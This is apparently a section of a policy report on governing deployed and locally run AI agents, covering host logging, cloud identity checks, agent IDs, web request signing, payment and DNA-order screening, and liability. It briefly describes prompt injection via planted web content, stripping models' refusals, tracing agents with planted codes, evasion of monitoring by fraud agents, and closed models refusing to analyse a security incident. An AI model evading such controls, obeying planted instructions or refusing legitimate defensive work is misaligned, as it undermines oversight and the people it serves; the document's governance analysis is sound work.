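OpenRouter passes requests from one account to many hosts and developers. It records the length and timing of each request, but keeps the prompt only if the customer opts in, if it contains suspected child abuse material, or if it goes to certain models under a policy called "Safety Retention". It screens all traffic for child abuse material, including that of zero-retention customers, which shows that a company can look for at least one kind of misuse without storing everything. Attempted break-ins are harder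 to screen for this way, because a legitimate security test can produce the same text.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of controlling deployed models and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial service, including account identity, request logs and a switch to cut off customers. The evidence came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it shows that hosts could build such controls but not that smaller hosts have. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Hadley raises a similar problem with private companies, which could serve a stripped model worldwide from a country with permissive laws.

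*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an arrangement that would reduce privacy less, in which an automated system keeps a log only when a very precise classifier detects a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Such a system could miss some attacks because, as Anthropic told its business customers, some look harmless until someone compares many sessions.

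Strict checks also shut out people with good reasons to use a dangerous model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that strict enforcement can keep researchers away. Researchers who study how models behave without refusals need the models that Hadley wants hosts to ask questions about.

### Repositories

Some companies both store models and run them, and Partnership on AI (2024) includes Hugging Face among them. On its repository, publishers can gate a model by requiring visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept the licence. The publisher can also approve each request by hand. This suits the middle stage of a tiered release, when only vetted researchers should have the weights, but it stops working if any of them reposts the file publicly.

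When one host removes a model, users can upload it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had put more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop a casual user.

Repositories can also record where a model came from. Partnership on AI suggests that developers release models with digital signatures. The developer calculates a short number, called a hash, from the whole file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check it against the signature to confirm that the developer published that file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an employer can detect tampering. But someone who removes a model's refusals can publish the result without a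 signature, and blocking known files by their hashes won't stop the altered copy.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

Several researchers want cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

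The training reports came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an older order, but they too seem to have stalled. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described them as a duty that would arrive soon. (VOVE ID sells identity checks.)

Ansari points out that such checks are harder to apply to the use of models than to training. Companies that train large models rent thousands of chips for months, so these customers are few and easy to identify. Agents send huge numbers of small requests, often through programs that nobody watches. The checks may also conflict with privacy law, which *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* treats as a serious objection.

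A cloud company can know a customer's name without knowing what the customer is doing. If the customer rents bare hardware and runs an open-weight model on it, the company would have to inspect the machine's contents to find out. It might one day do this through confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip processes data that the chip's owner can't read. A screening program could run there and send out only an alert. According to the same work, monitoring on the necessary scale probably wouldn't be legally or commercially viable. A cheaper method is to look for unusual patterns of computation, but an agent that commits fraud probably computes in much the same way as one that answers customers' emails.

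None of these controls covers Ines's laptop, because she can run a small agent on a graphics card from an ordinary shop. If shops recorded who bought these cards, most of the names would belong to people who play games. A cloud company would probably not notice someone training such an agent either, because Lù and Reddy trained theirs on eight chips in less than a day. Proposals to make chips report their location are aimed at data-centre chips smuggled to China. A control that worked on home computers would have to monitor what people run on them, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong.

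### Identifiers for agents

Since no outsider can watch a local model, some researchers would put the controls where the agent deals with other people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driving lessons, and describes several systems that would operate outside the agent.

One control is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. It could work like a number plate. Other drivers see only the plate, and the authorities can look up the owner after an accident. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a good reason to ask.

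An agent ID would be a unique number for one running agent. It could also carry information such as certificates about the tools the agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. If an agent splits a job among several helpers, the ID could link their actions to the original agent. A service could also give agents a separate entrance, or "agent channel". If a harmful message began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close that channel and leave the one for people open.

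Most of this is still at the research stage. Users could attach an ID to a local agent as easily as to any other, but certifying one would be harder because the user can change the agent after an audit. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, in which sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

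The systems also create privacy risks. A leak could expose whistleblowers, or show criminals which websites a wealthy person's agent visits, where they could plant instructions for it.

### Tracing an agent that has no ID

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it, for use only after the agent has caused trouble. Suppose an agent is harassing a company's support staff. An authorised investigator puts an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in a reply to the agent. If the agent uses a hosted model, its next request to the host will include the code. The investigator tells AI companies the code and the few minutes in which the agent must have read it, and the companies search their logs for the account that sent it.

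Chocron and colleagues report nearly perfect detection from simple codes when operators make no attempt to hide. An operator could write a filter that removes strange codes, so the researchers also hide the signal in things that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. An agent that doesn't receive this information does its work badly.

This could have helped after the break-in at Hugging Face, because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI had separately noticed that something had gone wrong in its test.

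An investigator can ask hosts of open-weight models, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, to search their logs, but this works only if they keep logs. If a Together AI customer has turned on zero retention, there is nothing to search. Log searches also can't find agents that run on local models, because no host has a record of them. If every large company searched and found nothing, the investigator would have some reason to suspect a local model, but the agent could equally well have used a host that nobody asked.

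### Signed web traffic

The identifier closest to everyday use is Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. It was still working on the draft in September.

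Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began listing signed agents without waiting for the standard. Lee's *The age of agents* announced the first group in August 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Goose, a free program that the company Block designed to run locally. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has counted signed agents among its "Verified" bots, which must identify themselves honestly and behave well.

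Even when an agent is labelled "Verified", its signature shows only that the holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that this doesn't reveal who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. The signature also doesn't show where the model runs. An operator with a bad reputation can drop one address and set up another.

### Three visitors to one shop

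Suppose the shop that sells Ines her printer ink gets three automated visitors in one afternoon.

The first is ChatGPT's browser, working for a customer. Each of its requests carries three extra lines. One gives the address where the public key is published, which Botcrawl's *ChatGPT Work Cloud Browser* lists as chatgpt.com. Another states what the signature covers, when it was made and when it expires. The third is the signature. The shop's server fetches the key from chatgpt.com, stores it for later requests and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the shop knows that the request came through OpenAI, but not which customer it was for. If the agent orders 400 cartridges by mistake, the shop can complain to OpenAI, which has the customer's account.

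Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls a service like this an "intermediary" because many people direct it, and warns that a site may trust the company that runs it without trusting every user. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on some information about the user.

Ines's own agent arrives next, without a signature, and opens 40 pages in ten seconds. The shop can tell from the speed that it is a program. Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major say explicitly that a site learns nothing about the sender from its absence. The shop can slow the agent down, ask it for a signature, or let it browse and require Ines to log in before she pays. Ines could also have her agent sign its requests and publish the key on her own website. The shop would see only an unfamiliar address on the agent's first visit, but would recognise the agent on its next one.

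The last visitor is also a local agent, and its owner has a stolen card number. It works through a normal browser on a home connection, pauses between clicks and makes occasional typing errors, so the shop takes it for a person buying ink. Web Bot Auth isn't used during the visit. The bank may stop the purchase if it asks the real cardholder to approve the payment on their phone.

### Logins and payments

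Bank checks work in the third case because they don't depend on recognising an agent. In the European Union, banks must confirm many online payments with a second proof of identity, whether a person or a program filled in the form. This takes an honest user a few seconds. An agent that controls its owner's phone could also approve the payment, so the check depends on how well the phone is separated from the device the agent runs on.

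Logins offer a similar control. When Ines connects her agent to her mailbox through the mail service's connection for programs, the service issues a token, a key that works only for that program. The service can limit the token to reading mail, or cancel it, which cuts off the agent's access to her mailbox even though the model can still run on her laptop. Chan and colleagues note that each token works with only one service, so tokens can't be used to link an agent's behaviour at the mail service to its behaviour at the shop. The account behind a login may also be registered under a made-up name.

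Payment companies are now adapting these checks to agents. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which is built on Web Bot Auth and lets shops recognise agents that shoppers have authorised. Google had announced a protocol a month earlier in which the buyer signs a record of what the agent may purchase. In the case of the 400 cartridges, such a record would show whether the customer or the agent had made the mistake.

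### DNA orders

When someone plans a biological attack with a local model, the supplier of the materials may have the only chance to notice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If a sequence matches, a biologist reviews it and asks the customer to explain the order. The check works the same way whether the customer designed the order with Claude, a local agent or a textbook.

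Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules in May 2025. The 2024 rules never covered private buyers, who can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or make short pieces of DNA on their own machine.

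AI can also weaken the check itself. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins would probably still work. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned toxins, but after an update the programs caught about 97% of the most worrying designs.

Screening reduces customers' privacy somewhat, since a stranger may read an unpublished research plan, but suppliers have to read the sequence anyway to make it. Screening is much less intrusive than searching people's computers, and it targets a step that an attacker would find hard to avoid.

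### Employers, liability and incident reports

An employer can monitor its agents without waiting for others to adopt a standard. It can route all requests, whether to a host or to a model on the company's own server, through one program that records the prompts, tool calls and results. It can then store the record where neither the agent nor its user can change it. On OpenRouter, an organisation's administrators can already view everything their staff's agents send, if they turn logging on. A useful log also records which email or web page the agent had just read, since that text may have contained hidden instructions.

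Chen and colleagues suggest treating an agent like a partly trusted delegate, with limited authority and a plan for recovery. An employer might let an agent draft payments but require a person to release them, with a log showing who approved each payment. Staff lose some privacy through this logging, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that European law may require employers to tell staff about it.

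Logs also matter when someone has to pay for damage. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a business that uses a local agent would be responsible for the agent's actions, whoever trained the model.

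This makes careful use more likely, but it depends on the victim finding the deployer and proving what happened. The evidence may be on a laptop whose owner can delete it. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove but dropped it in 2025. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they are directed at manufacturers and exempt free software developed outside a business. One remedy would be to presume fault when a business kept no log of its agent's actions, though the same rule would be hard to justify for Ines at home.

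Liability also discourages people from admitting accidents. Aviation, which Ansari looks to for lessons, has a partial answer. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar office could accept reports from people whose agents had deleted files or got into someone else's server. It couldn't cancel a victim's claim for damages, so the worst accidents might still go unreported.

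Agent programs could supply the other missing number, the count of tasks that went well. If a tenth of the 50,000 users in the earlier email-deletion example agreed to send anonymous counts of tasks and failures, the makers would learn of about 15 accidents in 150,000 tasks each month, provided users noticed the accidents. That is enough to detect a fault and see whether the next version is better. The users who agree may not be typical, and the counts would provide very little information about crime.

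Services can also make accidents easier to undo, which Chan and colleagues call rollback. A mail service that keeps deleted messages for 30 days lets Ines recover any that her agent deletes by mistake, wherever her model runs.

### Early access for defenders

Even if dangerous skills will eventually reach local models, defenders can use the time before then. A developer whose model is very good at finding software flaws can offer it first to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and hospital software, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

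How much this achieves depends on how long defenders have before attackers get a similar model. About five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, an open-weight model reportedly matched it at building attacks. Suppose maintainers need two months to find and fix a flaw, and half of the remaining unprotected computers install the fix each month after that. If attackers get a similar model after five months, one computer in eight is still exposed. If they get it after two, nearly all are. Delaying attackers by stopping distillation would therefore help, because each extra month after the fix is available halves the number of exposed computers.

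Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published fix, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Early access therefore helps least with equipment that people rarely update. It could harm the owners of that equipment if fixes come out faster than they can install them.

The developer also has to choose who counts as a defender. Large companies are easy to verify, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no security team or contract. Safeguards can also block legitimate defenders. Closed models refused to analyse the break-in for Hugging Face, which then used an open-weight model. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that supporters of open models used the incident to urge American policymakers to treat open weights as strategic infrastructure. An early-access programme would answer part of their complaint if it gave verified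 defenders a version that refuses less, but it would not help a defender who can't send stolen passwords to another company.

### Burdens on honest users

The common objection to identity rules is that only honest people obey them. Suppose that each day the ink shop gets 9,000 visits from people, 600 from signed agents, 390 from honest unsigned agents and 10 from fraudsters' agents that pass as people. If the shop blocks every unsigned visitor that looks automated, it turns away the 390 visits from honest unsigned agents and none of the 10 from fraudsters' agents.

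Signing requirements are hardest on small operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objected in 2025 that Cloudflare's programme required an application and a minimum volume of traffic, which one person's agent would never reach. If many sites came to treat unsigned agents as suspect, people might have to use a large company's agent on those sites and lose the privacy that led them to run a local one.

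*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a technical scheme in which an organisation would check an agent's operator once and issue a credential. The agent could then prove to any website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site could still limit each agent to, say, 100 requests an hour, but it couldn't block a particular agent or review its past behaviour, because it couldn't tell agents apart. If credentials are easy to get, an offender could also collect several. The paper presents the design as an early draft that has had little security analysis.

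Identifiers also help with accidents, where the operator has no wish to hide. If Ines's agent gets stuck and sends a shop the same order all night, a signature gives the shop someone to contact. Shops get this benefit even if offenders refuse to sign, as long as signing remains voluntary and brings some advantage, such as faster access.

For deliberate crime, the objection is largely right about web signatures but much weaker for payments and DNA orders. Checks on payments and DNA orders apply to everyone at the moment of a risky act, so an offender can't avoid them by passing an agent off as a person. Offenders can still use false papers or hire someone to pass an identity check, as the sellers of resold Claude accounts do, but that costs money and involves another person, who may leave records or talk.
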